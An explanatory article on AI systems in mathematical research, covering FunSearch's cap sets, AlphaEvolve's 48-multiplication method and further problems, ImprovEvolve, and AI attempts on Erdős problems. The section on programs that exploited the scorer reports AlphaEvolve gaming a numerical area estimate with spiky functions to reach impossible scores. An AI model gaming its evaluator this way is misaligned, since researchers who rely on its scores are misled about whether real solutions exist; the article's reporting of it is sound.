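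The researchers next restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. One string could then stand for all its rotations, which made the search space much smaller and longer strings practical. Strings with 15 entries gave a bound of 2.2194, and strings with 24 gave 2.2202. So about four fifths of the total improvement came after people had recognised the symmetry and changed the search to use it.

### Davis's criticism and the case for FunSearch

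Davis accepts the results but thinks the excitement about them was unwarranted. He calls them moderately interesting mathematically, but stresses that his ability to judge this is very limited. He doesn't think it is clear that FunSearch contributed much more to mathematics than earlier programs such as the one that proved the Robbins conjecture. People had to supply the scorer, the initial priority function and the program around it. Davis thought the most interesting part of the project was the discovery of the symmetry, but he gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. The paper and its supplement credit the observation to the research team as a whole.

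His other main objection is that the language model has to understand very little mathematics. FunSearch prompts it millions of times for a function similar to two others, and Davis writes that the model is never told what problem it is working on, so even a model that could solve the cap set problem outright would have no opportunity to do so. This is slightly overstated, because the published example begins with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the paper's account of how FunSearch builds a prompt doesn't mention removing it. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with the objection. They believe that the model uses little context about the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

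They base their case for FunSearch on the whole system's results. These beat the best known results, so the model cannot simply have retrieved them from its training data. Like Georgiev and colleagues on AlphaEvolve, they attribute FunSearch's success to searching among short programs. A few lines of code, for example, generate the admissible set of more than 200,000 strings. Davis replies that brevity cannot be the explanation, because a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. But that program would never finish in eight dimensions, and FunSearch discards programs that run for too long. His objection shows that brevity alone is not enough, but searching for programs that are both short and fast may still have helped.

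The evidence supports Davis most strongly on the bound for C, where most of the progress depended on human observation. It supports him less on the 512-point set, for which the researchers wrote a very simple program, started from a priority function that treated all points alike, and gave no hint about symmetry.

Davis also notes that the paper does not list the other problems the team tried, so its reported successes do not show how often the method works. Both sides agree that the method suits only some problems. It needs a fast scorer, a score that rewards partial progress, and a program with one part that the model can rewrite. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

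### What has happened to the two records

*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) reports that the record in eight dimensions still stood in November 2026. Holden, who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploration, coding and drafting, also shows how to obtain FunSearch's cap set from the Hill cap. The method replaces two of the Hill cap's six coordinates with four new ones. Both of the replaced coordinates are zero in 16 of the 112 points. If the values are written as 0, 1 and −1, where −1 is the same as 2, the other 96 points form 48 pairs whose members differ only in the signs of those two coordinates. Each of the 16 points becomes eight points, and so does each of the 48 pairs, which gives 128 + 384 = 512 points. Up to a change of coordinates, this is the set that FunSearch found.

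The same method, applied to a larger cap set from 1994, gives 1,104 points in nine dimensions, up from the previous record of 1,082. The new set consists of two copies of FunSearch's cap set, again up to a change of coordinates, and 80 more points. FunSearch's record was therefore close to a classical object, but nobody had found the connection. This fits the view that some problems stay open because people have overlooked something within reach of known methods. FunSearch produced the set and a program that gave clues to its structure, but the general method for building it came almost three years later.

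The bound on C has risen since 2023. Zhai and colleagues reached 2.2203 with X-evolve, in which the language model marks parts of a program as adjustable and an ordinary search tries different combinations. They also found 512-point cap sets in 3 of 5 runs, compared with 4 of 140 for FunSearch. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the X-evolve prompt told the model which coordinates to compare, including the pairs that form reflections. Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) reports that Eric Naslund later announced a bound of 2.22175, and claims a further increase to 2.2292.

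| Year | Lower bound on C | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell, with a SAT solver |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues, with X-evolve |
| 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund (announced) |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu (preprint) |

Searches for larger admissible sets were producing smaller and smaller improvements. Zhai and colleagues found that going from 15 to 21 entries added 0.0006 to the bound, going from there to 24 added 0.0002, and going to 27 added 0.0001. Lu instead changes the construction to allow lines in the small sets used as building blocks, while other conditions keep them out of the final set. The bound Lu claims improves on FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's improved on Tyrrell's. It comes from a recent single-author preprint and depends on a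 large computer enumeration, so it needs independent checking. If it is correct, changing the construction improved the bound far more than continuing to search for larger admissible sets did.

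## AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and 67 further problems

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch could change only one short function inside a program that people had written. AlphaEvolve lets the language model rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

AlphaEvolve replaces FunSearch's small code models with two stronger ones from Google's Gemini family. The faster model produces many suggestions, and the more capable one occasionally adds better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. Its prompts can include a description of the problem, earlier programs with their scores, and research papers, so Davis's complaint that FunSearch gave its model almost no information about the problem applies much less to AlphaEvolve.

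FunSearch needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to score a single candidate, and it drops weak candidates after a few easy tests. It can also track several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples. In tests on matrix multiplication, results got worse whenever they removed part of the system, including the larger model, the information about the problem and the freedom to edit the whole file. FunSearch had not benefited from larger models.

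People still supply the scorer and a first program. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, that program should already work but leave room for improvement. It can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number.

### Why fewer multiplications means decomposing a tensor

The best-known result in the paper concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If A and B are 2 × 2 matrices, each entry of their product C is a sum of two terms. The top right entry, for example, is

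c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Computing all four entries this way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Two of his seven products are

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Their sum is c₁₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The remaining entries are computed from five more products of the same kind, with p₁ used again in c₂₂. Strassen's method needs more additions than the usual method, but for large matrices additions take much less computation than multiplications.

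Finding such methods is equivalent to breaking up a three-dimensional table, called a tensor, into simple pieces. For 2 × 2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, one for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of those entries of A and B is a term in that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1.

Each of Strassen's products also corresponds to a table. Three lists describe p₁, with the entries of each matrix in the order 11, 12, 21, 22. The list for A is (1, 0, 0, 0), because p₁ uses only a₁₁. The list for B is (0, 1, 0, −1), and the list for C is (0, 1, 0, 1), because p₁ contributes to c₁₂ and c₂₂. Each cell of the table is the product of one number from each list. Strassen's seven tables add up to the full table, and any R such tables with that sum give a method with R multiplications.

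For 4 × 4 matrices, the full table has 4,096 cells. A method with 48 multiplications consists of 48 triples of 16-number lists, or 2,304 numbers in all. Finding these numbers is hard, but a program can check them almost instantly by adding up the tables and comparing every cell of the sum with the full table.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Strassen's formulas also work when the entries are matrices, because they always keep factors from A to the left of factors from B. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, one can therefore cut each into four 2 × 2 blocks and use Strassen's method on the blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, compared with 64 for the usual method. Repeating the step for larger n × n matrices takes about n^2.807 multiplications, where the exponent is log₂ 7.

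AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Used repeatedly on larger matrices, it lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it needs about 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 13.8 billion, or 12% fewer. Theorists already had methods with exponents below 2.38, but these are faster only for matrices far too large for practical use.

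Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program to rewrite, rather than having it search for the 2,304 numbers directly. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to bring the sum of the tables closer to the target. The scorer ran each version AlphaEvolve wrote from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that minimum. It also rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number, so that an accepted method would be exact.

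AlphaEvolve produced the improved optimiser through 15 successive edits. Among other things, the optimiser adds random noise, sometimes replaces values at random, and penalises values far from whole or half numbers. Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with several original ideas, though most of the ingredients are familiar in machine learning and the new part is combining them in a way that works on this problem. The same approach beat the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix, it reduced the number from 93 to 90. For 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the record of 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

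Novikov and colleagues present the 4 × 4 result as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting after 56 years. The last part of that claim, "in this setting", is important, because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed under other assumptions. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The product a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A, so one can compute it once and use it for every entry in that row of C. For 4 × 4 matrices, the method needs two new products for each of the 16 entries, plus eight for the rows of A and eight for the columns of B, for a total of 48. But the identity assumes that a₂b₂ equals b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so one can't apply the method repeatedly by splitting larger matrices into blocks. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built only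 for matrix multiplication, had reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

The claim that AlphaEvolve was first is also doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention in a footnote that a similar result predates AlphaEvolve's. The earlier result also used complex numbers, which no change of coefficients can remove.

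Dumas and colleagues did manage to remove them from AlphaEvolve's method. This made it more useful, since multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, which can easily outweigh the saving on ordinary matrices. Their approach uses a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If U, V and W are matrices with inverses, then

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

so one can transform A and B, multiply them by a known method, and then undo the transformation. This turns any method into another with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. They found a choice of U, V and W that makes every coefficient an ordinary fraction, and the result works in any number system that allows division by 2. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, then searched among such equivalent methods with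 random steps and found one with smaller rounding errors. Neither improvement came from a language model, but both started from the method that AlphaEvolve had found.

### Savings in Google's own systems

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on Google's computing systems. All the resulting figures are the company's own.

One task was to assign jobs to machines in data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more work, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for ranking the available machines. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the machine's score is

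−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms favour machines where c and m are similar. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 20 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 18 processors and little memory for them to use. The researchers developed the formula in a simulator, tested it on newer workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it across Google's data centres. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

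AlphaEvolve also sped up an important matrix routine by 23% on average, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. For one model, it made the code for attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. In a fourth, less impressive result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but tools that Google uses later in the design process independently detected the same redundancy.

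### The 67 problems

The same paper reports AlphaEvolve's results on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of them suggested by Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction for about 75% of the problems and improved on it for about 20%. In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, published a fuller study of 67 problems.

The researchers took solved and unsolved problems from the literature, mainly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry, and an AI literature search suggested at least one more. Most involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity, and for many, AlphaEvolve could work only on the bound that a construction can prove. The list was therefore well suited to the system. But the researchers reported every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. That makes the study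 better evidence of how often the method works than the FunSearch paper, which left out its unsuccessful problems.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several, and fell short on others.

| Quantity | Best known value | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | at least 592 | at least 593 | improved |
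| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | at most 0.380927 | at most 0.380924 | improved |
| Difference-basis constant | at most 2.6571 | at most 2.6390 | improved |
| First autocorrelation constant | at most 1.5099 | at most 1.5032 | improved |
| Uncertainty-principle constant | at most 0.3102 (announced) | at most 0.3216 | fell short |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal constant | exactly 1.5675 | at least 1.5080 | fell short |

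Some of the matches may reflect memory more than search. For several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the right kind of function within a couple of steps, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the language model recognising the problem. They saw no sign that it recognised the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, which concerns averages over intervals. AlphaEvolve beat the value of 1.5 once conjectured to be the best possible for that inequality, but stayed well below the exact constant. On the ovals problem, which concerns closed curves, it found the circle but missed a family of other curves that do equally well.

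For most constructions, the researchers used "search mode", in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early programs tend to make large changes, and later ones make finer adjustments.

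The second autocorrelation problem asks how close one can come to making all totals of two independent draws equally likely, if both draws come from the same distribution of one's choice. With two fair dice, for example, 7 is the most likely total. A perfectly flat total would score 1, while draws that are uniform between 0 and 1 score only 2/3. The record before the project was 0.8892, and a quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.8962. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimisation, which repeatedly moves in the direction that improves the score fastest. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It began using gradients too within a few hours, and eventually reached 0.961 with a distribution made of 50,000 steps.

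Search mode produces an object for one problem size, and that object is often very irregular. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve has to write a single program that works for every size, and the scorer averages the program's results over many sizes. This is harder, but the result may contain a pattern that people can understand and prove. The researchers got programs that generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve its best solutions for small sizes only.

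### What expert advice added

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and the language-model calls could be very cheap. They beat the published bound on the first autocorrelation constant for a few dollars by running a small model many times. But the results depended heavily on the prompt, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

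A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For instance, the differences between 0, 1, 4 and 6 include every number from 1 to 6. AlphaEvolve could not beat the best known bound for large n without advice, but it did so after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical family.

A much smaller hint helped with Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid with wrap-around arithmetic. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In a q × q grid where q is the square of a prime, the best known sets leave out about q^1.5 points. AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out only about q log q. The researchers then told it that q^1.5 was possible, without saying how. Nobody could give that hint with certainty for an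 open problem, but with it AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and later found ones that matched the known result.

Other users needed far more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The study also notes that the details of many scientific experiments become clear only after the first results.

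### Programs that exploited the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues several times saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in a scorer instead of finding real solutions. This happened on their first problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. Their scorer estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a very irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. For example, if a scorer measures a curve only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, it misses a tall spike at 0.005. A function with many such spikes then seems to have less area than it does, and dividing by an area that is too small inflates the score.

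The researchers noticed the loophole because the scores were impossible. One that gave only a slightly better score would have been harder to catch. In hindsight, they would have restricted the search to functions made of fixed-width steps, which worked well on the related problems and leave no room for spikes between the measurement points.

A stricter scorer is often slower. On the uncertainty-principle problem, the researchers compared a fast scorer, which used rounded decimals and could let errors through, with a slow one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres in 11 dimensions, they used a fast scorer followed by a rigorous final step. The scorer added up how far the spheres overlapped, so a near miss got a nearly perfect score. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, a theorem guaranteed that a slight adjustment would remove it.

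### From a construction to a formal proof

Generaliser mode led to one result for which AI systems found both the pattern and a formal proof. The problem is to find how few points a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, can have. The points are chosen from the p³ points with three whole-number coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around after p − 1.

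AlphaEvolve evolved programs that build a Kakeya set for any suitable prime, and the scorer averaged the sizes over many large primes. One program works for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The researchers then gave it to Deep Think, a Gemini system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a proof that the program works and a formula for the size of the set,

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

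For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. The researchers compared such formulas with the set sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, then translated Deep Think's argument into Lean.

The improvement is small. The first two terms are the same as in the best earlier construction, and only the remainder, which could previously grow in proportion to p, is better. The chain also failed in four dimensions, where Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers had to check it by hand. They found that the construction matched one in a published paper everywhere except in a three-dimensional part of the space. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, although the language model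 could have seen it in training.

AlphaEvolve gave researchers a starting point for a new bound on Nikodym sets in three dimensions. It built a promising set from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and improved on the best known bound. Tao developed this work in a separate paper. As with FunSearch's symmetric sets, people improved on the machine's result by simplifying it.

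Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. Their assessment supports the view that some open problems have solutions people overlooked, but gives no reason to expect the same method to solve the others.

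### ImprovEvolve and later records

Other groups soon built systems like AlphaEvolve. One of them, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), runs on openly available models and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) had the language model write three parts of a search program instead of the whole program. These parts produce a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb one at random. A fixed loop then repeatedly disturbs and improves the best arrangement found so far, with disturbances that start large and gradually shrink. This loop is a version of basin-hopping, an established optimisation method.

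One problem is to pack 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve reduced the larger hexagon's side from 3.9434 to 3.9301. Researchers using conventional optimisation software then reached 3.9249 without evolving any programs, and ImprovEvolve reached 3.9245. A person could therefore have beaten AlphaEvolve's packing with existing tools. On the first autocorrelation problem, however, the mathematician Damek Davis tried several optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

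Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved a program only for 11 hexagons and then used it for other numbers of hexagons. An expert also made three small edits to the program, switching to a different standard optimiser, softening the initial penalties for overlap, and allowing a longer search within wider limits.

| Hexagons | Best packing by people | Conventional software | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve after human edits |
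|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

The edits made no difference for 11 or 12 hexagons, where the evolved program already had the best result. For 17 and 23 hexagons, the program fell short of the record before the edits and beat it afterward.

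Human tuning mattered even more on the second autocorrelation problem. On its own, ImprovEvolve scored 0.9512, below AlphaEvolve's 0.961. Kravatskiy and colleagues then started from AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step distribution and edited the program to allow up to 1.6 million steps, which raised the record to 0.96258. Georgiev and colleagues had already predicted that more steps would help.

Kravatskiy and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, adjust the constants in the hexagon program in place of the expert. Its suggestions sounded plausible but made the results worse, raising the best side length for 11 hexagons from 3.9245 to 3.9270. In a conventional program without the three-part structure, similar edits led to overlapping hexagons.

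Evolutionary search may also struggle with ideas that score poorly until their code is completely right. In one reported test, Gemini 3 Pro was given the source text of the paper explaining the earlier record of 592 touching spheres in 11 dimensions and asked to reproduce the construction. It took about 20 rounds of conversation to get working code, and earlier versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. An evolutionary search would probably have discarded the idea at that stage.

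## Erdős problems attempted in bulk

Georgiev and colleagues picked problems that suited AlphaEvolve. The open problems of Paul Erdős are a less tailored test. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Bloom's website lists more than a thousand. Some are obscure and hardly anyone has tried them, while whole fields have worked on others for decades. Most require a proof, not an object that a scorer could rate.

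The collection is useful as evidence mainly because a team can run one system on hundreds of problems and count the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat Terence Tao's complaint that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures, which leaves what they call "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by its model Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but, as eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes, the company did not disclose how many.

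A success rate on Erdős problems still depends on how many easy ones the list contains. It is also weak evidence of how well AI would do in the rest of mathematics. Most of the problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which are more accessible to language models than other areas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

### Ten answers that were already in print

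In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil took his post down (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026).

The confusion came partly from the word "open". The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who describe the literature search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label. Sawhney and Sellke also reported finding published partial progress on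 ten other problems and corrected a misprint in an eleventh. The search was useful because Erdős's questions and their answers are scattered over many sources, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could find new proofs.

Others made the same mistake. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a machine-written proof for Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. They had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

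### From 700 problems to four new answers

The fullest early count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 700 conjectures. Google DeepMind led the team, which included Hou, Gukov and Barreto. In one week of December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini models, on every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open.

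| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Aletheia's check accepted many bad answers. Of the 200 answers that people could mark, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but worthless, because they answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Lean alone cannot catch such misreadings. Some came from mistakes on Bloom's website or in Erdős's papers, but more often Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions.

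For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia had identified a solution in the literature. For four more, it had apparently worked out its own solution, but people then found one already in print. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one of these, Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had answered Erdős. Another, Problem 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs of copying but could not rule out that it had absorbed a solution indirectly.

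This left four apparently new answers, two of which solved only part of a problem. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as they and outside experts found more of the solutions in older papers. The experts spent more effort on this literature search than on checking the mathematics. The mathematics was not always easy to check, though. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected that it justified one important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems", and further debate did not resolve the disagreement. The team eventually used the answer from another run.

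Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four answers was worth a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises for anyone who knew the literature. The best was the answer to Problem 1051, which people and AI systems later generalised into a paper. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except possibly 1051. This supports the view that a large volume of search can find answers that people have overlooked. But the yield was low, at four in 700, and came from problems on which few experts had spent much time. The Decoder reports that a separate database of AI attempts, compiled early in 2026 by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, shows success rates of one to two percent, again mostly on easier problems.

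### Formal proofs and the public record

In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported results from AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes proofs in Lean and can combine several agents, an evolutionary algorithm and the earlier prover AlphaProof. It proved or disproved nine of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the total cost per success was about 39 times that amount.

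Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine results concerned only seven problems, because some of the formal statements were parts or variants of the same problem. The system unambiguously resolved four. The answer to a fifth depended on how one interprets "density", and the other two remain open because the system settled only some of their parts or a variant.

The DeepMind team also tried a much simpler agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) that this agent also solved all nine problems, although the hardest ones cost more than with the full system. The comparison covered only problems that the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how the two agents would compare on the rest.

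Tao set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the problems. Early in 2026 Feng and colleagues listed ten problems on which a language model had autonomously found something new, including four from their own work. Bloom and Tao maintain a database of the status of every problem. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts the database's snapshot of 17 October 2026, when 576 of 1,221 problems (47.2%) were resolved, up from 35.5% in the first snapshot. By then 318 problems had solutions in Lean.

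These totals do not separate AI solutions from human ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before the first AI proofs, 111 problems on Bloom's site moved from open to solved, or five or six a month. Feng and colleagues counted 483 solved problems in early 2026, and the total grew by about ten a month from then until mid-October. AI probably accounts for much of the difference, but literature searches and newly listed problems may have contributed.

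### FrontierMath Erdős

These rates are hard to interpret because the problems range from easy to hard. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI therefore built a harder test, FrontierMath Erdős, from problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. He acknowledges that the selection reflects his own taste, and seven of the problems are about one of his favourite topics, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

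The test has 68 conjectures written in Lean, and a model solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It can use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access or human help. Comparator then checks each submission against the original statement.

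A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's budget was larger than intended because the researchers did not yet know its prices and counted its usage at about half the actual cost. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. It also solved a third problem for $405, but the researchers did not count this solution because it exceeded the spending limit.

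They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

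The computing cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved two problems every time but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. Success evidently depended far more on the problem than on luck within an attempt, although repetition can help, since one run in three succeeded on Problems 548 and 571. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon".

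A model can fail this test even if it has the right mathematical idea. Lean's library omits many standard theorems, so the model may have to prove them before it can use them. The AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, for example, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model that found a similar proof during the test would probably have run out of money before finishing the formal version.

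### Short proofs that people had missed

Three of Astra's five solutions are relevant to whether hard problems can have easy answers. Problem 548, posed by Erdős and Sós in 1962, is the conjecture that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. For k = 3, the only tree is a path of three points, and the conjecture is obvious because a graph in which no point belongs to two edges has at most n/2 edges. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, and a collection of Erdős's problems on graphs called the general conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

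Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. Put the points in any order, and count the later points that share an edge with the first. Now add up these counts over all possible orders. Each edge can supply the first point in two ways, and the other n − 1 points can then come in any order, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Next choose a tree T with k points. The central step is a proof by induction that the same total is at most

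C(T) + (k − 2)n!,

where C(T) counts only the cases in which the points up to and including the later one contain a copy of T rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of T at all, C(T) is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain T.

Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. For Problem 126, Astra found three different elementary proofs. The problem is to determine how many primes must divide at least one of the sums formed by adding two different members of a set of n whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for any lower bound that grows faster. Astra's best proof gives a lower bound of a constant times the square root of n.

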